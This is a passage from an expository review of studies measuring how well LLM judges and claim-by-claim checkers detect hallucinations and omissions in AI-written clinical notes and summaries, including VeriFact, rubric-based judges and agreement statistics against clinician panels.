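Farrow and colleagues tested the effect of specific criteria more directly, using 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers from another dataset, MedHallu. One rubric had 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy and completeness. Another had about 29 criteria per question, most of which named particular facts.

| Judge | Paired discrimination, general rubric | Paired discrimination, specific rubric |
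|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.583 | 0.785 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.649 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.826 |

With the specific rubric, the smallest judge did almost as well as GPT-4.1 with the general one, because the specific rubric supplied the medical knowledge. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the specific rubric, GPT-4.1's paired discrimination on the hardest hallucinations fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

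This test favoured the specific rubric because the model that wrote the rubric was given most of the research abstract the correct answer came from. A small language model that only compared each answer with the abstract did nearly as well. The advantage came mainly from having the right evidence, which a checker for clinical notes also has in the transcript.

In the invented cough consultation, the AI scribe doubled the ramipril dose, left out the penicillin reaction and added normal heart sounds. Different rubric items would make different demands on a judge:

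| Rubric item | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|
| Is the note clear and well organised? | Assess the writing, which none of the three errors affects |
| Are all the drug doses accurate? | Find each dose in the transcript and compare it with the note |
| Does the note give ramipril as 5 mg once a day? | Look for one fact |
| Does the note record the childhood rash from penicillin? | Look for one fact |
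| Is every statement in the note supported by the transcript? | Split the note into statements and search for evidence for each |

The items about ramipril and penicillin are the easiest to apply, but someone has to write new ones for every consultation. They also can't catch the invented heart sounds, because nobody would think to write an item about an examination that the transcript never mentions. Catching an invented fact requires a check that starts from the note.

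Farrow and colleagues tried a check of this kind on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, leaving out errors that only removed text. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, searched Google for each one and judged whether the results supported it. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of these errors, all of which the rubric had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those claims were wrong.

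## Claim-by-claim verification by language models

Farrow and colleagues' claim checker had to search the web because the medical answers in its test had no source text. A hospital discharge summary can be checked against the patient's record, but the relevant line could be in any of dozens of notes. VeriFact, a system from Stanford, splits the summary into short claims, searches the record for evidence on each one, and has an LLM judge give a verdict. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues described the system in *VeriFact* in January 2025, and *NEJM AI* published the final study that December. One of the researchers, Nima Aghaeepour, co-founded a company and advises several others, including Medeloop AI.

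### From summary to verdict

VeriFact's test texts are "brief hospital course" sections, which recount what happened during a patient's stay. One describes a 77-year-old man who came in with an infected bile duct, and includes the sentence, "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means inserting a breathing tube.

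An LLM rewrites this sentence as two claims, one about the drugs and one about the tube. According to its prompt, each claim should make a single assertion and make sense on its own, without pronouns. VeriFact splits every note in the record the same way and stores the resulting claims as facts.

For each claim, an embedding search finds the record facts with the closest meaning, and a second search looks for shared words. Another model, called a reranker, then reads each fact alongside the claim and puts the most relevant facts first. The judge gets up to 50 facts, usually with the type and time of the note each one came from. It chooses one of three verdicts and writes a short reason:

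| Verdict | Meaning | Claim from the summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The facts fully back the claim | He had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Several notes list it |
| Not supported | The facts contradict the claim or back only part of it | He was intubated because of worsening septic shock | Nursing notes say it was for a procedure |
| Not addressed | The facts don't mention it | He came in vomiting | No retrieved fact mentions vomiting |

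This summary had 30 claims. The judge called 27 supported, two not supported and one not addressed.

A compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, did the splitting and the judging. It also wrote the summaries, so if it misread a note while summarising, it could misread the same note again while checking.

One of the worked examples in the judge's prompt describes an HbA1c (a measure of blood sugar over recent months) of 6.8% as normal, although 6.5% is the usual threshold for diabetes. The example's verdict is still right, because 6.8% doesn't support the claim of "poorly controlled" diabetes.

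### 13,290 statements and 25 clinicians

Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that also supplied the rule-based module's discharge summaries. For each patient they used two summaries of the same stay, one written by the hospital's clinicians and one by the LLM. They split each summary into atomic claims and, separately, into sentences, which produced 9,108 claims and 4,182 sentences, or 13,290 statements in total. The final version of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements.

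Three clinicians labelled each statement using the same three verdicts. They could search the patient's notes but didn't know whether a person or the LLM had written the summary. In total, 25 clinicians, who all co-authored the study, spent 1,618 hours labelling, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label served as the correct answer. For 478 statements, all three clinicians chose different labels, so other doctors decided the answer.

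The next table gives VeriFact's best result for each kind of text. The last column treats "not supported" and "not addressed" as one verdict.

| Statements | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact and the answer key | With two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| LLM-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Human-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
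| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

The *NEJM AI* version reports a best figure of 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task because its 92.7% is higher than the clinicians' best figure, 88.5%. But the 92.7% is for sentences, while the 88.5% is for atomic claims. The clinicians' figure also measures agreement with one colleague, while VeriFact's measures agreement with a majority vote, which is easier to agree with because voting cancels out many individual mistakes.

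To see how much this matters, suppose there are only two labels and each clinician independently picks the right one 94% of the time. Two clinicians would then agree 88.7% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), and a fourth clinician with the same skill would agree with the majority of the other three 93.1% of the time. By that standard, VeriFact does somewhat worse than an ordinary clinician on atomic claims, at 88.8%. The same calculation for sentences gives about 90%, so VeriFact does somewhat better there, at 92.7%.

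### Accuracy by verdict

Overall agreement can also hide poor performance on errors, because most statements in the LLM-written summaries were supported.

VeriFact was good at recognising supported statements. It was much worse at choosing between the two negative verdicts, and called too many statements "not supported" when the clinicians had chosen "not addressed". For sentences from LLM-written summaries, the configuration the researchers examined in detail never used "not addressed". In the bile duct case, for example, VeriFact labelled a history of cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease, as "not supported" because the retrieved facts didn't mention it, although by definition that made it "not addressed".

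Whether the record contradicts a statement or doesn't mention it affects what a clinician does next. A contradiction probably needs correcting, but an unmentioned statement could be either a hallucination or something new that the clinician knows and wants to add.

Merging the negative verdicts raised agreement by 12 to 14 percentage points for the human-written summaries. The people who wrote these had talked to patients and read notes that are missing from MIMIC-III, so many of their statements were not in the record. For atomic claims from the LLM-written summaries, merging added only half a point. Nearly all of the remaining 10.7% disagreement was therefore about whether the record supported the claim, which is the question a checker most needs to get right.

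The clinicians also disagreed most about possible errors. When at least one clinician labelled an atomic claim from an LLM-written summary "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When three clinicians split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so a result of 34% means that the great majority of these claims split the panel. The answer key is therefore least reliable for the claims a checker is supposed to catch.

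The drop on human-written text may also matter in practice, because clinicians who edit AI drafts add things the record doesn't contain. Chung and colleagues expect that this could lower agreement on atomic claims from 88.8% towards 79.2%.

The judge is also old. For the final study, Chung and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, all much weaker than the strongest models available in December 2026.

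### Wrong verdicts from bad splits

A bad split can turn a correct sentence into a false claim. One LLM-written summary listed a chest X-ray, a heart tracing, CT scans and an echocardiogram, then said that the tests showed no sign of several conditions, including orbital cellulitis. The wording was a little loose, but a doctor would have understood it. From this, the LLM extracted the claim that the echocardiogram showed no orbital cellulitis. That claim is nonsense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye, so no note in the record could support it.

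Checking whole sentences, by contrast, makes it harder to tell which claims failed. The first sentence of the bile duct summary contains nine claims: the patient's age, diagnosis, three symptoms and four earlier illnesses. VeriFact flagged two of them. If it had checked the sentence as a unit, one negative verdict would have covered all nine, and the clinician would have had to find the two that caused it.

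Sentences from human-written notes can also be impossible to judge, because clinicians write fragments, questions and instructions. In these notes, 19.8% of sentences made no checkable statement, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims when the LLM rewrote the same notes in that form.

The result also depends on which model splits the text into claims. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, compared several models on clinical notes and found that Gemini extracted relevant, correct facts, while Llama 3 extracted fewer and was inconsistent. The judge checks only the extracted claims, so if a model skips a sentence in the summary, any hallucinated fact in that sentence goes unchecked.

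### Wrong verdicts from bad retrieval

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. These results are for LLM-written summaries, with reranking, facts in date order and a search of the whole record:

| Facts given to the judge | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| 25 | 85.3% | 91.6% |
| 50 | 88.8% | 92.1% |

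If a judge is given only the five top-ranked facts from the record, it will probably flag a true claim whose clear evidence is ranked sixth. This problem is worse because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but slightly reworded copies can still fill the list. Agreement on atomic claims was still rising at 50 facts, the most the researchers could test on their hardware.

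Missing evidence can also hide an error. Suppose a record shows that doctors started a patient on aspirin on Monday and stopped it on Wednesday after a bleed. If the search returns only Monday's note, the judge may accept a summary saying that the patient went home on aspirin.

Even with the right facts, the judge's verdict can depend on their order. One claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The search returned seven facts. One was that he had taken the wrong drug, and two others linked his confusion to an infection. With the most relevant facts first, the judge labeled the claim "not supported", citing the infection. With the same facts in date order, it labeled the claim "supported", citing a nurse's record of the mix-up. But the nurse's note established only that he took the wrong drug, not that it caused his confusion.

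Overall agreement was similar for both orders, so the average gives no warning that individual verdicts can change this way.

VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a doctor corrects a mistaken diagnosis, VeriFact can still find the old note and count it as support for a summary that repeats the mistake.

### A missing follow-up appointment

VeriFact can't detect omissions, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, because it only checks claims that are in the summary. In the bile duct case, doctors put in a stent to drain the duct and planned to repeat the procedure in four weeks. The summary includes this plan. If the LLM had left it out, the share of supported claims would have barely changed, from 27 out of 30 (90%) to 26 out of 29 (89.7%), but the next doctor might not have known that the patient needed another procedure.

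Leaving out the three flagged claims as well would raise the score to 100%. This is a concern because the LLM-written summaries were already short, with a median of 164 words compared with 334 for the clinicians'.

### Removing facts from the source

BN and colleagues planted errors with far less expert time by removing facts from the transcript and leaving the summary unchanged. They used ACI-Bench, a public set of transcripts with matching clinical notes, which they call summaries. Claude Sonnet 3.5 listed the atomic facts in a summary, selected some unrelated ones, and rewrote the transcript without them. Each removed fact then became a known hallucination in the summary. Medical scribes checked the 570 rewritten transcripts and corrected 428 lines, fewer than one per transcript on average.

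To get natural errors, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3.1 write summaries from prompts of varying complexity. The scribes counted the errors in each summary, including inferences and misunderstandings as well as outright hallucinations.

BN and colleagues tested two main kinds of detector. General detectors, most of them developed for other kinds of text, return a score for the whole summary. Some of these test whether a text **entails** a statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. AlignScore does this sentence by sentence, while FENICE first extracts claims from the summary. The researchers' own detectors instead count unsupported facts, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 to extract them.

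The table shows the correlation between each detector's output and the number of errors. "Serious" errors are all errors except those about the patient's age or sex.

| Detector | Removed facts | Natural errors | Serious natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Claude, asked once for a count | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
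| Facts from both texts, compared by Claude | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Facts from both texts, compared by embeddings | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Facts from the summary, looked up by Claude in the transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

FENICE had the highest correlation on removed facts but almost none on natural errors. BN and colleagues think it may have reacted to the heavy rewriting of the transcripts, which natural errors don't involve. A developer who compared detectors only on planted errors would have chosen FENICE, even though it was one of the worst on real summaries.

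The best fact-counting detectors held up better. They extract facts from both the transcript and the summary, then count the summary facts with no match in the transcript. Comparing the facts with embeddings worked about as well as asking Claude to compare them, and costs much less per comparison. But even the best correlation on natural errors, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error counts.

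Checking each summary fact against the full transcript worked less well than checking it against a list of facts extracted from the transcript. The researchers had expected the opposite, since extraction can strip away context. They suggest that a short list of facts is easier to search than a long conversation. That may not hold for newer models, which handle long texts better than Claude Sonnet 3.5.

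These correlations don't show how often a detector raises a false alarm. If a detector reported five errors too many in every summary, its correlation would be a perfect 1, but a clinician would have to dismiss five false flags per summary. The researchers also report correlations without their sign, so a score that moved in the wrong direction would look as good as one that moved in the right direction.

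Incomplete splitting also distorts the error count. BN and colleagues say that Claude often failed to break text into atomic facts. If "35-year-old man with hypertension" isn't split and the age, sex and diagnosis are all wrong, the detector counts one error instead of three.

### Entailment in both directions

MedFactChecking uses entailment to check separately for added and lost facts. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (*From Generation to Collaboration*, 2026) built it for a narrower task, in which an LLM edits a doctor's reply to a patient to make it more empathetic. Luo works at the AI scribe company Abridge, and the other researchers work at the Mayo Clinic.

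The doctor's reply is the source text, and the edit should keep every medical fact in it. As in EMSDialog, the checker therefore doesn't have to judge which facts are relevant. It also doesn't need a search step like VeriFact's, because the replies average only 66 words.

Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the medical facts from both messages, ignoring expressions of sympathy. It then checks whether each message entails the facts from the other one. This gives two scores:

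- **Fact-Recall** = facts in the original that the edited message entails / all facts in the original
- **Fact-Precision** = facts in the edited message that the original entails / all facts in the edited message

Suppose a doctor writes, "Your PSA is undetectable. You can ride a bike from six weeks after surgery. Call us if you see blood in your urine." (PSA is a blood marker for prostate cancer.) The edited version reads, "It's great that you want to get back on your bike! Your PSA is undetectable, and you can ride from six weeks after surgery. A softer saddle can help."

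Each message has three medical facts. The edit keeps two of the original three but omits the warning about blood, so Fact-Recall is 2/3. The original supports two of the three facts in the edit but not the new advice about the saddle, so Fact-Precision is also 2/3.

If the edit had also changed six weeks to four, both scores would fall to 1/3, because the original fact would no longer appear in the edit and the new one would have no support in the original. An altered fact therefore produces two flags, one for the missing fact and one for the unsupported fact.

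Luo and colleagues used 163 real exchanges with patients who had had their prostate removed. When they told Gemini to make the replies extremely empathetic, Fact-Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.78 while Fact-Recall stayed about the same, so the model was adding unsupported facts rather than dropping the doctor's.

Gemini's standard edits also scored higher than those of three smaller models. But Gemini checked its own edits and may have been more likely to accept its own phrasing.

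### Correct flags and covered errors

To test the checker itself, the researchers used edits by Llama 3.1 8B, and two machine learning scientists reviewed every flag:

| Type of flag | Facts checked | Flagged | Confirmed | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the edited message | 1,230 | 262 | 219 | 83.6% |
| Lost from the original | 934 | 191 | 139 | 72.7% |

Many of the wrong flags came from paraphrases that kept the meaning, which Gemini reported as lost or added facts because it applied entailment too strictly. The wrong flags make the edits look worse than they are. Gemini reported 20% of the original facts as lost, but only 15% were confirmed lost.

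The scientists reviewed only the flagged facts, so these figures don't give a detection rate. Some of the 968 facts that passed as supported could also be hallucinated.

In a separate test, two urologists read all 163 edited replies without seeing the checker's results. They found fabrications or clinical problems in 32. The most common problem was a follow-up recommendation that the doctor hadn't made (13 cases), followed by speculative or inaccurate clinical statements (11). The rest contained unnecessary advice, false reassurance or needless alarm.

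The researchers then sorted the checker's flags into the urologists' categories. They counted a problem as covered if at least one flag from the same reply fell into the same category. The checker covered 29 of the 32 problems (90.6%), but only half of the cases of false reassurance.

The 83.6% and 72.7% measure how often a flag is correct. The 90.6% is closer to a detection rate, since it measures the percentage of problems noticed by experts that the checker also flagged. A checker could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

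Coverage is also a lenient measure, because a flag in the right category counts even if it is on a different statement from the one the urologist objected to. The checker raised an average of 2.8 flags per reply, which gave it several chances to match.

A correct flag may not be clinically important either. The scientists confirmed 219 added facts, but the urologists objected to 32 replies. If each of the 29 covered problems came from one added fact, only 11% of the 262 flags for additions would have marked something the urologists considered a problem. The other confirmed additions may have been harmless, such as advice to use a softer saddle, but a clinician would still have to read each one to find out.

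The urologists' categories all concern what the edited reply said, so the test doesn't show how many clinically important omissions the checker would find.

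## How closely LLM judges agree with clinicians

Luo and colleagues compared their checker's flags with the problems two urologists had found. When a judge scores a whole text, researchers more often report a single figure for how closely its scores follow those of clinicians who read the same text. These figures can hide the errors that matter most, even though some are high enough to suggest that the judge could replace the clinicians.

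### A nine-part score for record summaries

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest favourable results for LLM judges. Most of the researchers work at the University of Wisconsin, and some at Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. They wanted to check summaries that three LLMs wrote to brief a doctor on a patient's earlier visits before a new one.

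The judge applied the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), a rubric that the group had already developed and tested with physicians. Eight of its nine attributes are scored from 1 to 5: citation of sources, accuracy (meant to capture hallucinations), thoroughness (meant to capture omissions), usefulness, organisation, comprehensibility, succinctness and synthesis. The ninth is a yes/no question about stigmatising language.

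Seven physicians scored the summaries, and the judge got the same patient notes, summary and rubric. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, did best when its prompt included five scored examples. On 40 test summaries, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' scores. Each summary took it 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, compared with about 600 seconds and an estimated $50 for a physician. Replacing one of the seven physicians with the judge didn't significantly change the panel's reliability.

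Agreement depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o reached 0.73 at best, and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.33 before further training. Several copies of o3-mini that discussed the scores did worse (0.77) than one copy alone. In one case, the single copy noticed a statement that was out of chronological order and gave 3 for organisation, as the physicians had. The copies that discussed the scores missed the error and agreed on 5.

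Two other studies had similar results. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (September 2026) covers AI answers to patients' questions about surgery. Its judge and the physicians chose the same category out of four 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a jury of LLMs can reliably replicate experts' fact-checking of clinical summaries.

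### How a high correlation can hide an error

An intraclass correlation (ICC) compares two kinds of variation. Croxford and colleagues used a version with this formula:

ICC = (B − E) / B

B measures how much the scores vary between summaries. E measures how much the judge and the physicians disagree after removing any constant gap between their scores. If the judge and the physicians give low scores to the same summaries, E is small and the ICC is close to 1.

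Like the correlations in BN and colleagues' test, the ICC is unaffected by a constant gap between scores, so a judge that always scores one point too high can still get a perfect 1. This matters because o3-mini's scores usually matched the physicians' or were one point higher.

The ICC is also a poor measure of how well a judge catches rare errors. Suppose physicians score 40 summaries for accuracy. They give ten summaries a 5, ten a 4, ten a 3 and nine a 2. The last and most dangerous summary gets a 1 because it lists a patient with a severe penicillin allergy as having no allergies. If the judge gives the first 39 the same scores as the physicians but gives the last one a 5, the ICC is still 0.92.

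The published figure also pools the attributes, so close agreement on organisation can offset weaker agreement on accuracy. It compares the median score of the seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the judge. If three physicians notice an invented drug and give a 1 while the other four miss it and give a 5, the median is 5, and a judge that misses the drug too appears to be right. A hospital that runs the judge only once per summary will get noisier scores than the study did.

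This version of the ICC describes how reliable the two sets of scores are when averaged together. The equivalent for one set alone is 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or about 0.69, which is close to the 0.68 that Croxford and colleagues got with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement.

None of this means that o3-mini missed dangerous errors. The researchers compared scores, not individual errors, so the study gives no detection rate.

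### Missed and invented hallucinations in radiology summaries

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on hallucinations separately. The study used the Russian-language records of 30 patients in Moscow who were having an abdominal CT scan. Six LLMs each summarised every record for the radiologist, giving 180 summaries. Three radiologists from a group of 18 agreed on scores for each summary.

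Six LLM judges then scored the same summaries: Mistral-Small-3.1, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b, Granite 4.0, DeepSeek-R1-32B and T-Pro 2.0. All six are small enough to run on two graphics cards and far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The best judge reached 0.76 on relevance, and the six judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on whether a summary contained a hallucination.

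Agreement may be even weaker than it looks from those figures. When W compares two sets of rankings with no ties, unrelated rankings give 0.5, not 0. If each calculation compared the radiologists' agreed ratings with one judge's, a W of 0.55 would correspond to a rank correlation of about 0.1. This conversion is rough because yes/no ratings produce many ties, which can lower W.

The judges made errors in both directions:

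| Patient record | Summary | Judge's verdict | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smoker, no mention of alcohol abuse | Heavy smoker who abuses alcohol | Nothing added | Missed hallucination |
| Abdominal pain, nausea and weakness | Shortness of breath, cough and fever | These complaints aren't in the record | Correct flag |
| Chest X-ray dated 4 April 2025 | Describes that X-ray | No X-ray from that date in the record | False alarm |
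| Squamous cell carcinoma of the lung | Non-small-cell lung cancer | Diagnosis not confirmed by the record | Disputable, because squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer |

The numerical scores were unstable too. Mistral rated the completeness of one summary as 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10. It listed the same faults each time, but the first three scores are near the top of their scales and the last is below the middle.

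In a pilot study from the same Moscow centre, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2025), Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues tested two judges, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B. Experts had found nine hallucinations in the summaries written by Qwen3-32B, and each judge found two. Nine errors are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but seven misses are unlikely to be due to chance alone. In another case, a judge failed to notice that a summary gave the patient's temperature as 39.0 °C instead of the recorded 36.6 °C.

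Sometimes a judge flagged an error but lowered the wrong score. One summary listed a man's age as unspecified, although the record gave it as 77. The judge flagged this but took marks off for grammar and terminology. A developer who looked only at the hallucination score would have missed the error.

Borisov and colleagues advise against using LLM judges to search for hallucinations. Their results support this advice for small models that a hospital can run on modest hardware, but can't show whether it applies to larger ones.

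### Agreement in three judging formats

In November 2026, the German team of Pakull, Warmer and colleagues published *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, a broader test with larger models. They used texts from University Hospital Essen that clinicians there had already assessed. They tested six judges with publicly available weights: two versions of Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B and Magistral-Small. They left out closed models because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies.

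The judges worked in three formats. For each format, the researchers picked a judge that agreed well with the experts and calculated what would have changed if it had replaced them:

| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score each criterion, mostly from 1 to 5 | LLM summaries of medical reports and nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Choose the better of two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by an LLM | The winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons |
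| Say whether a section contains an error | 710 sections of letters explaining cancer specialists' recommendations to patients | The judge missed 10.2% of major or critical errors |

For the scoring tasks, the usual agreement coefficient still looked good, between 0.62 and 0.87 depending on the judge, prompt and dataset. It can be that high even when more than half the ratings change, because near misses get partial credit. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts as 94% agreement (1 − 1²/4²).

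These near misses matter more because they were not evenly split between scores that were too high and too low. The chosen judge, gpt-oss-120b, overrated accuracy much more often than it underrated it. For the report summaries, the share it overrated was 64 percentage points higher than the share it underrated. A hospital relying on its scores would have thought the summaries more accurate than the experts did. The judge tended to underrate thoroughness.

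The LLM judges agreed least with the experts when comparing two texts. Their agreement coefficient was between 0.20 and 0.50, compared with 0.78 among the experts. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed the judge's choice in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. All six judges were also biased towards LLM-written text. The experts preferred the clinician's discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while gpt-oss-120b preferred it in 66.3%.

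Flagging errors is the format closest to what a checker does in a clinic. The detection rate ranged from 13% for MedGemma-27B, which was trained on medical text, to 90% for Qwen3-235B, both with detailed rules in the prompt. Medical training therefore didn't guarantee that a model would find medical errors. The Qwen3-235B configuration that found 90% of the errors also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts (0.52), which the researchers attribute to a high false-alarm rate. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering had fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors.

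No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats. Adding the written rules from the human raters' training to the prompt moved the 1-to-5 scores further from the experts' for every model, but improved error detection for four of the six. Examples of scored texts helped all six models compare summaries but made Qwen3-235B miss more errors.

Pakull and colleagues also report that the scoring judges diverged most from the experts on texts where the experts were unanimous. However, their measure of divergence compares the whole spread of ratings and is stricter when all the experts choose the same number. The average size of the judges' errors fell slightly on those texts.

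Each format used different texts, so the study can't show how much the format matters. Letters to patients may be easier to check than discharge summaries. But a judge that scores summaries well still needs a separate test before a hospital uses it to flag errors. Pakull and colleagues would use even the best of these judges only to select texts for a clinician to review.

### When clinicians are an uncertain standard

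All these comparisons treat the clinicians' verdict as correct. That assumption is weaker in mental health, where people often disagree about what a good reply should contain. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbot replies to people seeking mental health support.

There is no patient record to compare these replies with, so "hallucination" and "omission" have different meanings here. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot recommends "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that doesn't exist, which counts as a hallucination. In an example of omission, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend but doesn't give a crisis line or recommend emergency or professional help.

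GPT-4o, the paper's example of the LLM judges it tested, had an accuracy of 52% according to the abstract and 54% according to the introduction. The researchers balanced the classes in their experiments, so these figures are barely better than guessing. In the replies as collected, 87 out of 4,418 contained a hallucination, so a program that passed every reply would be 98% accurate without catching any hallucinations.

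In their alternative, an LLM gives 15 narrower ratings, such as how much a reply hedges or contradicts itself. A conventional classifier then learns to combine these with the judge's scores. It reached an F1 of 0.72 for hallucinations and 0.64 for omissions on the researchers' own dataset.

However, people also did badly against the final labels. The average annotator had an F1 of 0.54, even after the researchers excluded everyone who scored below 0.2. Licensed mental health providers averaged 0.43, while the general public averaged 0.67. The researchers suggest that patients and carers have useful first-hand experience. Or the labels, which required agreement between people from different groups, may not reflect clinical judgement very closely. Either way, some of the LLM judges' apparent errors may be disagreements about what a reply should say.

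Clinicians also miss clear-cut errors. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors planted in simulated discharge summaries, while oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. A judge that agreed perfectly with those specialists would have missed about half the errors.

The planted errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and conflicting laboratory values, which a reader can check by comparing two pieces of text. It is much harder to judge this way whether a reply to someone in distress is adequate. This fits the finding of *Artificial Authority*, a review by a Mayo Clinic team (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), that LLM judges agree best with clinicians on objective questions.

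In one study the review describes, five LLMs judged answers to patients' medical questions. They averaged 97.6% accuracy on whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, but 70.0% on how much harm it could do and 68.2% on whether it left something out. Serious departures from the consensus were rare, which made high accuracy on that question easier to reach. The low figure for missing content fits Fox and colleagues' finding that judges were close to guessing on omissions in visit notes.

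### Valid inference or invented diagnosis

In the lung cancer example from Moscow, the judge flagged "non-small-cell lung cancer" because those words weren't in the record, even though the term follows from the recorded diagnosis. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that judges often make this mistake, and that published hallucination rates are too high as a result. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and therefore benefits from lower rates.

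The study compared two judges on LLM-written notes for 100 consultations. The first had to mark a claim as a hallucination unless the transcript stated it explicitly. The second also accepted synonyms, standard summary phrases and inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It could look up terms in medical vocabularies, and it had to search the facts from every section of the note before rejecting a claim.

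The literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims as hallucinated, compared with 9.1% for the second judge and 10.4% for human annotators. In a note with 30 claims, that would be ten or eleven flags from the literal judge and about three each from the second judge and the annotators.

Vachhani and colleagues report no claim-by-claim agreement, so the second judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims despite their similar average rates. In a set of notes with 100 claims, for example, the annotators could flag ten and the judge nine others, giving rates of 10% and 9%. The paper also doesn't name the judge model. The researchers changed the instructions and added the vocabularies at the same time, so the effect of each is unknown.

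The paper's sample consultation shows where the two standards part. A man has burning stomach pain and takes ibuprofen every day. The doctor orders tests, including one for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach. The literal judge rejected all of these claims and the second judge accepted them all:

| Claim about the consultation | What the transcript contains |
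|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril | The patient says "Zestril", a brand name for lisinopril |
| Pain is postprandial and nocturnal | The pain comes after meals and sometimes wakes him |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms and tests that fit an ulcer, but no diagnosis |
| Alert, in no acute distress | No such observation |
| Consider referral to a gastroenterologist if symptoms persist | No mention of a referral |

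The first two claims only change the wording, and a judge that rejects them is wrong. The other three add information. An ulcer is a sensible suspicion, but when the patient asks whether it's serious, the doctor says they need to do tests. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without "suspected" or "possible", so the next doctor could take it as an established diagnosis. In the researchers' classification, the example of a valid inference is "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease), which keeps the uncertainty missing from the note.

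"Alert, in no acute distress" is also hard to justify. The second judge's instructions allow it if the patient's vital signs are normal, but nobody mentions vital signs in the transcript. The phrase is the same kind of claim as "Heart sounds normal" in the invented cough consultation.

The sample note contains another unsupported detail, a "15 pack-year" smoking history. Pack-years are packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years but not how much, so the figure assumes a pack a day. The paper's table of example claims doesn't include this detail.

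Human annotators may be unreliable on this point, because clinicians also turn suspicions into diagnoses. Fox and colleagues compared reference notes with their transcripts and found that "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis, a type of change they counted as a discrepancy. Annotators who are used to writing notes this way might accept the same change in an AI scribe's note, and a lenient LLM judge would then agree with them.

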